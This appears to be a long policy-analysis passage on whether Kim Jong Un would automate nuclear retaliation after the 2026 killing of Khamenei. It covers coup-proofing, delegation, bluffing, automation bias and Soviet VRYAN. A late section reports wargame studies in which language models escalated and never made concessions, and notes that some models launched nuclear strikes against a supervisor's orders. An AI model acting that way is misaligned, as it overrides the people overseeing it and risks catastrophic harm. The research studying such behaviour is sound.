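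The deaths of the men killed with Khamenei matter as much as his own, because a ruler would naturally delegate to such men, and a single attack killed them along with him. A single attack could also kill Kim together with the nuclear command body to which Article 89 lets him delegate.

South Korean analysts expected Pyongyang to see the killing as a threat to its own leader. Go Myong-hyun of the Institute for National Security Strategy said in The Korea Times' *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as 'much more real'* (2026) that the operations in Iran and Venezuela had turned American decapitation from theory into practice. Cha Du-hyeogn of the Asan Institute thought the North Korean elite might draw two lessons. Iran showed that a country can be attacked before it has built a bomb, so North Korea must keep its own, but the speed of the strikes also suggested that even a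 leader with nuclear weapons could be "taken out". Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons, however, so the operations show what American and Israeli forces can do but not what they would risk against a state that has them.

Kim's public behaviour does not suggest panic. According to WTOP's *Después de Irán y Venezuela, Kim Jong Un debe decidir cómo lidiar* (2026), North Korean state media condemned the war but left out Khamenei's death because the news would remind North Koreans that someone can track and kill a supreme leader. Kim appeared in public within days, whereas his father disappeared from view for weeks when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Chad O'Carroll, who runs the Korea Risk Group, concluded that Kim was not hiding and thought that in Kim's place he would want some kind of talks with Trump. Oh Gyeong-seob of the Korea Institute for National Unification expected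 North Korea to keep repeating that any leadership strike would bring immediate nuclear retaliation, while leaving room to negotiate. Kim can make that threat whether he plans to carry it out through a machine, a prepared order or a group of loyal officers.

Later events in Iran complicate the case for a machine. On 20 March Iran fired two ballistic missiles towards the American and British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. Tehran denied the launch, although Iranian state media reported it. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, read the launch as the work of commanders acting for an absent leader, because Khamenei's son and successor was in hiding. Nobody outside has verified a photograph or recording of him since the February strike. If Isfahani is right, officers kept fighting after their ruler's death without a machine to make them. But they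 also fired twice as far as the 2,000-kilometre limit Khamenei had set, so a dictator could equally conclude that officers stop obeying him once he is gone.

Iran's government also survived. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, both with unusually good intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. Bennett thinks intelligence on Kim would almost certainly be worse. This should make allied planners less confident about decapitation, but it is little comfort to Kim, because Khamenei died even though the Islamic Republic survived.

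Usher, by contrast, argues that a leader who thinks he is on a list of targets acts first rather than waiting to find out whether the threat is real. If so, a living ruler would order an early strike and would not need automation. Rulers seldom record what they would do in this position, so experiments are one of the few ways to study it.

### What players did when they feared losing command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups, which differed only in what they were told about cyber-attacks on nuclear command systems. One group was told that the neighbour could probably cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons,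 one that they could do this to the neighbour, one both, and a control group neither.

In the milder of two scenarios, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the disputed region and sent in security forces. In the other, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players then explained their choices in individual surveys.

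The teams most likely to use nuclear weapons were those that could attack the neighbour's command system and whose own launch system was secure. If fear of losing command made leaders shoot first, the teams with a vulnerable launch system should have used them most. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, and 9% did in the harsher one, all of which could attack the neighbour's command system. The rate was 21% among teams that had this ability and were not vulnerable, 11% among those that had it but were vulnerable, and zero among those that were only vulnerable. In this last group, 60% of players in the milder scenario and 48% in the harsher one said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

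Fear had a different effect on teams with a vulnerable command system. Many planned to give launch authority to lower commanders, and some wanted to automate nuclear use. One team would stress "dead hand orders" to its forces, so that the enemy would know that a first strike meant its own death. Another wanted to disconnect its command system and make it autonomous. A third told its lower commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy about the order. Schneider and colleagues concluded that these players were replacing the uncertainty of a hacked network with a certainty that might be misplaced.

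It is harder to tell how common this was, because the article gives no percentage for automation. Jacquelyn Schneider told Ross Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (The Atlantic, 2023), that players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch fully "with surprising regularity". She attributed this to wishful thinking by people who did not understand how uncertain the algorithms were. The players rarely explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. Some of the wording is also ambiguous, since a "dead hand order" could be an instruction to human officers.

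The players and their situation were also very different from North Korea's leaders and theirs. Andersen describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, but the full sample was more mixed. About 71% were American, 18% were students or in entry-level jobs, and 16% said they had technical or policy expertise in nuclear matters. The two countries in the game were equals, whereas North Korea faces a far stronger enemy. No player's life was at stake. One player reported being overruled and "impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons, which would not happen to Kim.

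The game is therefore good evidence that people who expect to lose control of their nuclear weapons may want a machine to launch them. It did not test whether distrust of officers has the same effect, because the players had no reason to fear a coup. If anything, the results make dictatorship look less important, because groups of mostly American professionals turned to automation without a dictatorship.

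Nuclear command hubs that process most of the information are efficient, but *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that they can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. This may be a further problem for a centralised system like North Korea's.

### Would a smaller threat weaken the incentive?

In the invented calculation, lowering the threat of attack from 10% to 2% was enough to make centralised control the safest choice. South Korea tried to reassure the North about this threat on 1 March 2026, the day after the strike on Tehran. In a speech, President Lee Jae Myung repeated that his government would respect the North's political system and refrain from hostile acts. Leif-Eric Easley, a professor of international relations, doubted in The Korea Times' *US strike on Iran dampens prospects for Trump-Kim talks in April* (2026) that this would reassure Pyongyang. He expected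 Kim to conclude from the strikes that he should avoid dealings with Seoul that could weaken his regime.

The United States went further in August. Trump ordered a reduction in joint exercises with South Korea, calling them an "inappropriate and hostile" signal, and the allies cancelled the second half of their main summer exercise, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026*. Cancelled exercises can easily be resumed, and South Korea's defence minister said that training would continue throughout the year. Neither step removed a missile that could reach Kim, and there is no evidence yet that either changed how he controls his weapons.

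Allied planners have a serious argument that threatening Kim less, to discourage a hypothetical automated launch system, would weaken deterrence against the nuclear weapons he already has. They state in their published doctrine that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South will "result in the end of that regime". Kim values his life and his rule above almost everything else, so threatening both is the most likely way to stop him from using nuclear weapons. Bennett thinks this threat was a powerful deterrent in the past. Seoul's planners add that Kill Chain and missile defence make a nuclear attack less likely to succeed, which gives Kim less reason to try one.

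The answer holds only as long as Kim believes that he will survive if he doesn't use his weapons. The threat to destroy his regime then gives him a reason for restraint, but if he expects an attack anyway, he has a reason to make sure that his weapons fire after his death. The killing of Khamenei, who had no nuclear weapons and died in the first strike of the war, made that expectation more plausible. Bennett now wants Washington to reconsider the threat, mainly because he doubts that it could be carried out.

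The allies could try to keep the threat of punishment while reducing the fear of a surprise attack. Seoul designed its new Strategic Command to run all three plans, and the United States has wanted to tie it closely to the joint American and South Korean command. Work attributes this partly to American concern that Seoul might otherwise escalate a crisis on its own. Choi proposes shared rules to keep AI from setting the pace of a conflict, and crisis communication between Seoul, Washington and, as far as possible, Pyongyang. Such measures would give Kim a way to check whether an explosion is the start of a war before he, his officers or a machine responds.

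They would not be easy for him to trust. In 2019 a South Korean government that wanted better relations with the North gave Kill Chain and the retaliation plan less hostile names, but it kept both plans and did more than its conservative predecessors to improve the weapons they depend on.

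## The case that dictators would keep the decision in human hands

On one view, the launch decision is the last one a dictator would give up. P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, predicts that no government will ever hand nuclear launch to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are the least inclined to do so (Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*). The case for automation rests on the opposite assumption, that a frightened ruler would give up the decision if a machine could carry it out more reliably than his officers.

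Much of Singer's article concerns restraints that Kim Jong Un does not face. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Singer expects that an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would soon lose the power to do it. Singer gives dictators only a few sentences, arguing that they dislike handing important decisions to anyone or anything else and noting that China's rules reserve nuclear command for one man. Judging whether this holds for North Korea requires other research on coups, nuclear command and the war in Iran.

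### Power while the ruler is alive

Singer thinks political leaders have too much confidence in themselves to let AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Kim has another reason to refuse. Smith and Bernstein point out that if he let officers decide on nuclear use, North Koreans might wonder why he could not delegate other important decisions. Giving that power to a machine could raise the same question.

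A reader commenting on Singer's article said its argument held for a first strike but not for retaliation, and cited the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent. This is a serious objection because a dead-hand system acts only when the ruler can no longer make the decision himself, so it takes no control from him while he is alive and in touch with his forces.

But a machine could, as Khang Vu warned, mistake a loss of communication for a decapitation strike. If Kim were alive in a bunker, cut off and hoping for a ceasefire, the machine would take the decision from him just when he most wanted to hold back. Smith and Bernstein describe a strategy in which Kim keeps sole authority until deep into a war, because he expects any nuclear use to end his regime and wants to stop the fighting while he is still alive. Under this strategy, his unfired weapons are his main leverage. He could set the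 machine to wait for two days of silence instead of an hour, but the enemy might destroy the launchers in that time.

### Weapons that no rival can use alone

Dictators protect themselves with measures that researchers call coup-proofing. They split the armed forces into bodies that watch each other, rotate commanders, and give the best posts to relatives and others who depend on them. This tends to make an army worse at fighting. In a 2016 article, Brown, Fariss and McMahon linked this weakness to a search for substitutes, such as unconventional weapons. A ruler in this position badly needs his nuclear weapons and has good reason to keep them away from his generals.

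In a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, eds., 2022), Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver examined whether fear of unrest leads states to control their nuclear weapons more tightly. They compared eight nuclear powers other than the United States and the Soviet Union. Apartheid South Africa fits the idea well. It built each bomb in two halves and kept the halves in separate vaults, away from the aircraft. To have a bomb assembled, the president had to give simultaneous orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains of command.

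France does not fit well with the idea that leaders who fear a coup keep tight control of nuclear weapons. In April 1961 rebel generals seized Algiers while France was preparing a nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara, an episode that the Strategic Studies Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* examines as a possible "nuclear coup". Yet France seems to have left its armed forces in control of nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War. Pakistan and North Korea fear both unrest at home and a stronger enemy abroad. Arceneaux and Feaver conclude that each probably keeps tight central control in peacetime and would give commanders the ability to launch early in a crisis.

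These two governments therefore seem to manage the conflicting dangers by choosing when to trust people with the ability to launch. The comparison cannot show that they rejected automated launch, because it sorts countries by when officers gain that ability and has no category for automation. But automated launch would fit badly into a coup-proofed arsenal, because the warheads would already have to be mounted on the missiles. If North Korea's party holds the warheads and its army holds the missiles, as some accounts say, automating launch would require Kim to give up a separation that protects him from both.

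He could do this only in a crisis, when his crews would be assembling the weapons anyway. This answers the coup-proofing argument well, but it creates a timing problem.

### The people behind the machine

Machines do not plot by themselves. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva about rulers who might turn autonomous weapons on their own people, Roff noted that a ruler need not worry about whether such weapons will keep supporting him or ask for more money. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power, but that future AI could let them replace many of those people with systems loyal to one person.

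Forethought also warns that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. The people who write the launch software, install the sensors, replace the batteries or hold the key that turns the system off could tamper with it, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit them or break in. An engineer may be able to change a line of code alone, whereas a general who plans a coup usually needs other officers, and the secret police could discover their meetings. Kim can also watch a general for years, but he can never fully test a system whose only purpose is to start a nuclear war after his death.

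Some of the AI's builders might be foreigners. Kim Sang-bae, in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* (2026), reports that North Korea gains AI technology and experience through Russia, China and open-source software. Kim Jong Un's police cannot question programmers who work abroad. A simple rule-based trigger would avoid much of this problem, because a small team in Pyongyang could write it and check every line.

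A dictator may also fear generals far more than engineers. If an engineer sabotages the machine so that it never fires, the ruler loses nothing while he is alive, provided his enemies do not find out. A general who turns against him has troops near the palace. In the invented calculation, the machine's risk of disobedience would have to rise from 1% to 5%, the same as for the officers, before delegating to officers became as safe as automation. The people who build and maintain the machine could also be disloyal, but this defeats the case for automation only if they are about as dangerous as the officers it would replace.

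A machine that launched nuclear weapons whenever Kim's signal stopped might discourage a coup, because officers who killed him would probably die in the war that followed. But it would also start a nuclear war if he had a heart attack, and plotters could get around it by first capturing whoever sends the signal.

### One mistake would be enough

Suppose a power failure cuts off communication with Kim's bunker and an explosion at a nearby fuel depot sets off the sensors. The automated system fires at South Korea, and the allies carry out their promise to end his regime. Kim loses his regime to a system he built to protect himself, although nobody had attacked him. A human crew might have called someone or waited before firing.

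If Kim switched the system on only in a crisis, it could not make such a mistake on an ordinary day. But the risk would be just as high during a crisis, when jamming, cyber-attacks and explosions are most likely to look like the start of a decapitation strike. A dictator who values his own survival has as much reason as anyone to care how often the system would actually make mistakes.

He would also have to switch the system on in time. Giustozzi (2026) points out in *Managing chaos* that embassies around the region had begun to evacuate the day before the strike that killed Ali Khamenei, so the Iranian leadership had some warning. Khamenei mostly lived in underground bunkers, but he met his senior officials at his residence to spare them the indignity of the tunnels. A ruler who misjudged the danger that badly might also have left the system off. If he kept it on all the time to guard against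 surprise, he would bring back the peacetime risk.

### Officers who carry on without him

A ruler can threaten retaliation after his death without a machine, by passing on launch authority or by leaving instructions for people to carry out. War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear states have procedures for passing launch authority to another institution, such as a government minister, if the leader is lost. Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" on taking office. The letter is kept in a safe aboard each missile submarine and tells the commander what to do if contact with the government is lost.

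Iran has tried something similar in war, although without nuclear weapons. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Revolutionary Guard from 2007 to 2019, divided its command into 31 cells that could each fight alone if the others were destroyed (The National, *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*, 2026). An Iranian deputy defence minister said in an interview that by March 2026 every commander had named successors three ranks down (The Straits Times, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say*). After Khamenei's death, Iran attacked targets across the Middle East for days. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said military units were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance".

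This partly answers the objection that one strike can kill a ruler and his deputies together, because the next rank can take over if it is elsewhere. But Iran's mid-ranking officers now had the power to attack neighbouring states, and on the fifth day of the war Iran fired on Turkey, a NATO member. A similar misjudgement with nuclear weapons could lead to the country's destruction.

Kim would also find the Iranian system hard to copy. The Guard had prepared for nearly twenty years, and it serves a revolution meant to outlast any one leader. Smith and Bernstein expect that a line of several successors would make North Korea's command harder to destroy, but would also add to the rivalries that Kim may fear most. The people he would have to trust also know where he is and could reveal it. Giustozzi writes that Iran's leaders knew Israel had spies "in very high places", and that the Americans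 received a tip about Khamenei's last meeting.

Enemies could also bargain with human delegates. Smith and Bernstein suggest that the allies might offer Kim's heir a "golden parachute", a safe future in return for nuclear restraint. The allies could also warn missile commanders that they will answer for any launch, and promise to reward those who hold back. Nobody can make such an offer to a machine once it is running. This is probably the best remaining reason for a dictator to want one, because qualities such as fear, doubt and concern for their own future make officers safer than a machine but also make their retaliation less certain.

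### What an enemy could fake

Singer argues that AI would have to be better than people at nuclear decisions and also extremely hard for an opponent to fool. It would have no nuclear war to learn from. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that may not exist in war. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, can learn from millions of payments because the bank later finds out which ones were fraudulent, but armies have no comparable record of confirmed decapitation strikes.

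This is a strong objection to a system that has to judge whether a nuclear war has begun, but a weaker one to a rule based on hours of silence, which needs no training data. An enemy could still deceive the simpler system. If American hackers learned to copy the signal the machine uses to confirm that Kim is alive, the United States could kill him and keep sending it, though officers might notice that nobody had heard his voice.

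Singer adds that armed forces want AI for finding small, moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are meant for large ones that planners have usually chosen in advance. This is one reason armed forces may have little use for AI in choosing nuclear targets. But a dead hand appeals for a different reason, the fear that nobody will be left to give the order.

### Whether a dictator cares about retaliation after his death

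The invented calculation assumed a ruler who cares only about his own survival. Kim may have other motives, and Narang and Sagan warn that revenge and megalomania motivate some personalist dictators. Such a ruler might want to destroy his enemies even if he were about to die.

If Kim Jong Un cares about his family's rule, he has reason to keep the decision to retaliate in human hands. Nuclear retaliation would invite an American response that could kill his sister and children and would almost certainly end the dynasty. He would therefore want a person in charge who could judge whether any of the family or its rule could still be saved. A machine with a fixed rule would retaliate without making that judgment, destroying what he had hoped to leave behind.

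Deterrence depends less on what Kim wants than on what his enemies think he wants. An enemy does not know whether Britain's letters of last resort order retaliation, so it has to plan for the possibility that they do. Kim could try to get the same benefit by claiming to have a machine that would retaliate, while keeping the decision to himself.

The invented calculation shows why a dictator might be tempted to bluff. At a 10% threat of attack, a real machine cut his total risk from 10.6% to 6%. If the enemy were certain that a nonexistent machine was real, his risk would fall to 3.1%, because the bluff would deter attack without any risk of the machine launching by mistake. Each ten percentage points of enemy belief take 0.75 points off the original 10.6%, so the bluff lowers his risk more than a real machine only if the enemy thinks the machine is more than about 61% likely to exist.

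It may be hard to hide that a claim is false when foreign spies are looking for such secrets, and the claim gives no protection once they discover the truth. But Kim does not have to claim much, because the word "automatically" in the 2022 law is vague enough that his enemies cannot rule out a machine that would order the launch.

### What to expect if this view is right

If threatened dictators automate nuclear launch, growing fear of decapitation should lead Kim to keep missiles ready with their warheads mounted and able to fire without a crew. If dictators keep the decision in human hands, the same fear should lead him to appoint deputies, build spare command posts, prepare orders in advance and set up faster links to the launchers. If Kim lost trust in his generals, the first view predicts that he would replace them with a machine, and the second that he would purge them and tighten his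 control of the warheads. Cheaper and more reliable AI should make automated launch more likely on the first view but change little if dictators want humans to decide.

The public evidence from 2026 fits human control somewhat better than automated launch. The new constitution lets Kim delegate nuclear authority, although parliament adopted it so soon after Khamenei's death that the drafters may not have been reacting to his death. Kelly, a Korea specialist at Pusan National University, sees a dangerous command dilemma in Kim's 50 new launchers, but nothing published suggests that Kim has responded by automating launch. In early October North Korea tested a missile that, according to state media, used AI to adjust its course. *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (New Vision, 2026) reported that Kim praised the "strategic missile soldiers" for their "counterattack posture".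 AI in the missile and soldiers at the launcher are what we would expect if Kim wanted to keep the decision in human hands, but a government secretly building a dead hand would also praise its soldiers.

If North Korea began to keep missiles armed with nuclear warheads at uncrewed sites in peacetime, that would be strong evidence against the view that its ruler would keep the launch decision in human hands. A ruler who had built an automatic launch system would also have reason to tell his enemies, since it can't deter them if they don't know about it. A ruler who only wanted them to fear such a system would be more likely to keep the word "automatically" in his laws and show them no equipment.

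## The case that AI will shape the decision without taking it

Kim Jong Un could keep sole authority over his nuclear weapons and still use them because of a computer error. His staff might rely on a program that falsely detects an attack or lists only options that involve firing first. On this view, the main risk is AI's influence on the information and options that leaders receive. Singer expects no government to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but thinks AI is making people more likely to launch them.

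Singer also doubts that any leader would blindly follow an AI's advice. That may be true if the leader knows the advice comes from an AI. But a general who briefs Kim may have taken his map from one AI program and his list of targets from another, and Kim may never learn which parts a person has checked.

### What the software leaves out

A warning centre takes in far more information than it can pass on, and software can select what to report by ranking signals and dropping those that score low. Suppose a North Korean program monitors an American and South Korean exercise. It reports that forty fighters have taken off and that tanker aircraft have moved, but drops an intercept showing that the families of American soldiers are still at their base. The United States would probably have sent the families home before attacking. Everything in the report is true, but without the intercept Kim's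 generals mistake the exercise for preparations for an attack.

The United States plans to use AI in this way on a large scale. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for joint command and control in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information so that commanders can act faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command with joint command and control.

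Software can also narrow a leader's options. If a planning program lists a strike on an airfield, a strike on a port and a strike on Guam, Kim may choose freely among them without considering whether to wait. Singer notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. A program that produces a finished plan in seconds could show a leader such an idea before anyone has argued against it.

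### How readily people follow a machine

These errors matter less if people catch them, but automation bias makes that harder. People may act on a wrong output or miss something the machine did not point out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, discusses an older experiment that found both problems. In it, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people who had no aid.

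Such mistakes also led to three deaths in 2003, in two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to software that failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft or missiles, and partly to units that habitually relied on the automatic settings.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment on the subject with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice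 about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. People who knew a little about AI seem to have relied on it most, though changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. They focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9%. These figures understate the problem because the AI was right in about half of the rounds. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after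 adjusting for age, skill at the task and other differences.

The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point. The researchers had also surveyed the civilians three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a serious problem. But that figure probably includes many people who had the right answer from the start and kept it, since the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice.

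Even an error rate of 8.3% would be tolerable if several people checked each alarm independently. Two officers with that error rate would both accept a wrong alarm only about 0.7% of the time. In practice, their judgments would not be independent, because they would be looking at the same screen and the second would often know what the first had decided. In North Korea, the second might also be afraid to disagree.

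More accurate software does not necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning crew that has gone ten years without a false alarm may have stopped checking whether alarms are real.

### VRYAN, a computer that measured Soviet fears

In the early 1980s, long before modern AI, the Soviet Union tried to calculate the danger of an American nuclear attack. Soviet leaders feared a surprise strike on their command system, and in 1979 a KGB institute began to look for ways to detect preparations for one. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the effort using East German and Soviet intelligence files. In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the United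 States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". They announced Operation RYaN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

The operation relied on spies who looked for signs of war. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its London office to find out, among other things, how much blood the blood banks held and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. A later catalogue listed 292 such indicators, some as specific as activity in the White House parking lot.

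American sources call the operation's computer model VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was partly declassified in 2015, says the model was meant to measure the balance of power objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the report as saying that the model had more than 40,000 weighted elements and that over 200 KGB employees worked just on entering new data.

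The data were the weak point. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Suppose blood donations rise after a public appeal. An officer sees nothing alarming in this but reports it because headquarters has asked for the figure, and a clerk enters it as a sign of preparation for war. The calculated danger goes up, and headquarters tells every office to watch blood banks more closely. The result seems objective because it comes from a computer, but people who already expected an attack chose the indicators and their weights.

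Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that Soviet leaders really feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of such an exercise. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent but ample evidence that the risk of war by miscalculation had grown. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses archives from the former Warsaw Pact to argue that war was not close and that RYaN was still a fledgling research project in 1983.

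The dates in the East German files support Miles on this last point. The KGB created a special division for the operation only in July 1984, and East Germany began collecting information for it in earnest in 1985. VRYAN is therefore weak evidence that a computer nearly started a war, but better evidence that an organisation can turn its leaders' fears into data and present the result to them as a calculation.

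### Would a dictator be easier to mislead?

RYaN's origins made honest reporting hard. A KGB officer who reported no signs of an attack would have contradicted both Brezhnev and Andropov, who became the Soviet leader in November 1982. Kim's officers have at least as much reason to be careful, because he often replaces senior commanders.

Intelligence agencies in democracies, which have no dictator to please, can also leave out inconvenient facts. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war with the United States. The Advisory Board later found that the evidence did not support such certainty, and that the agencies had explained away facts that did not fit.

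But mistakes were easier to correct in Washington. In June 1984 the intelligence officer responsible for warning summarised much of the contrary evidence in a memo, which the director of the CIA forwarded to President Reagan. The Board later interviewed dozens of officials and told the White House bluntly what had gone wrong. Some on the Soviet side had doubts too. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, wrote in 1984 that analysts had to keep asking whether events amounted to a crisis, and a senior KGB officer voiced concern about false indicators. The monthly reports nevertheless continued until April 1989, when the Cold War was almost over. This suggests that democracies can deceive themselves too, but that autocracies may take longer to discover their mistakes.

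AI could in principle help a dictator with this problem. A program that analyzes satellite images and radio intercepts directly might show Kim things that his officers would withhold to protect their careers. But officers still have to choose and label the examples it learns from. If they label every allied exercise as preparation for an attack, because none of them wants to be blamed for missing a real one, the program will learn to do the same. Its warnings would then reflect the officers' fears while seeming to Kim to be independent of them.

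### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could give a leader bad advice even if its information were correct. Researchers have studied this by having models play the leaders of fictional countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a single model played all eight countries in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation started without a conflict. The models seldom used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that another team obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes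 against a supervisor's orders.

The best-known study of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), came from King's College London in February 2026. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose what to announce and what to do, which did not have to match. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games and 329 turns.

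At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Singer and many news reports described this as the models reaching for nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which sounds as if they did so in nearly every decision. Individual models also used them in fewer games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

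Two other results matter more for a model used as an adviser. The models never chose any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A staff officer who tells a model that the regime will fall by morning might therefore get much more aggressive advice than one who describes the same battle without a time limit.

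None of this shows what North Korea would do. The models had to win a contest over territory, some playing a leader who liked taking risks. No humans played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the scenario. With 21 games, one or two different endings would change many of the percentages.

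Real leaders also have families, rivals and memories of earlier crises, and they can ignore a model's advice. The simulations are more useful as tests of the models. Before an army starts using a model, for example, they can show that it never proposes a concession. But the results do not carry over to the next version, and AI companies have already replaced the models that Payne tested.

### Less time to decide

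Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Singer thinks hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. This would be a large change for Washington or Moscow but a smaller one for Pyongyang, which an ordinary ballistic missile from South Korea can already reach in minutes.

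Kim may worry more about the pace of a conventional war. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of twenty people using Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people did during the invasion of Iraq. By Singer's count, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. A ruler who expects such a campaign may fear losing his launchers and command posts before he has made any decision about nuclear weapons.

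Horowitz expects such a fear to make launch on warning and delegating launch authority more attractive. AI that helps an enemy find nuclear weapons could add to the fear. Horowitz also expects people under time pressure to rely more on quick, intuitive judgement.

AI could, for example, combine signals from underwater sensors to follow submarines through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this will make the oceans transparent, because the sensors would need better batteries and communication under water is difficult. But overestimating a technology can also be dangerous. Singer recalls that before the First World War many thought railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage, a belief that helped hurry Europe into a war in which the defender proved stronger. Singer finds a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first.

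### Evidence that may be fake

Kim would have so little time to decide that a fabricated video of South Korea's president announcing an attack could lead to a launch even if it fooled his staff for only twenty minutes. According to Singer, leaders in two nuclear powers, the United States and Pakistan, have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

Kim may be less exposed to social media than most leaders, since his information comes through state channels. But this also leaves him fewer ways to check a report, with no free press to consult and few foreign leaders to call.

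Fakes can also do harm by making people distrust genuine messages. Suppose a South Korean missile goes off course and hits a base near Pyongyang. Within minutes, South Korea's president appears on video to say it was an accident. The video is genuine, but Kim's advisers ignore it because they know how easy it would be to fake one before an attack. A working hotline would help if the people at both ends could prove who they were.

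### How AI could make a mistaken war less likely

Horowitz also makes the opposing argument that human operators get tired, angry and confused, and that a program that recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. Suppose a missile would land eight minutes after launch and the staff need six minutes to confirm the alarm and brief the leader, which leaves him two minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff's work to three minutes, he has five, which may be enough for someone to notice that a second radar shows no missile.

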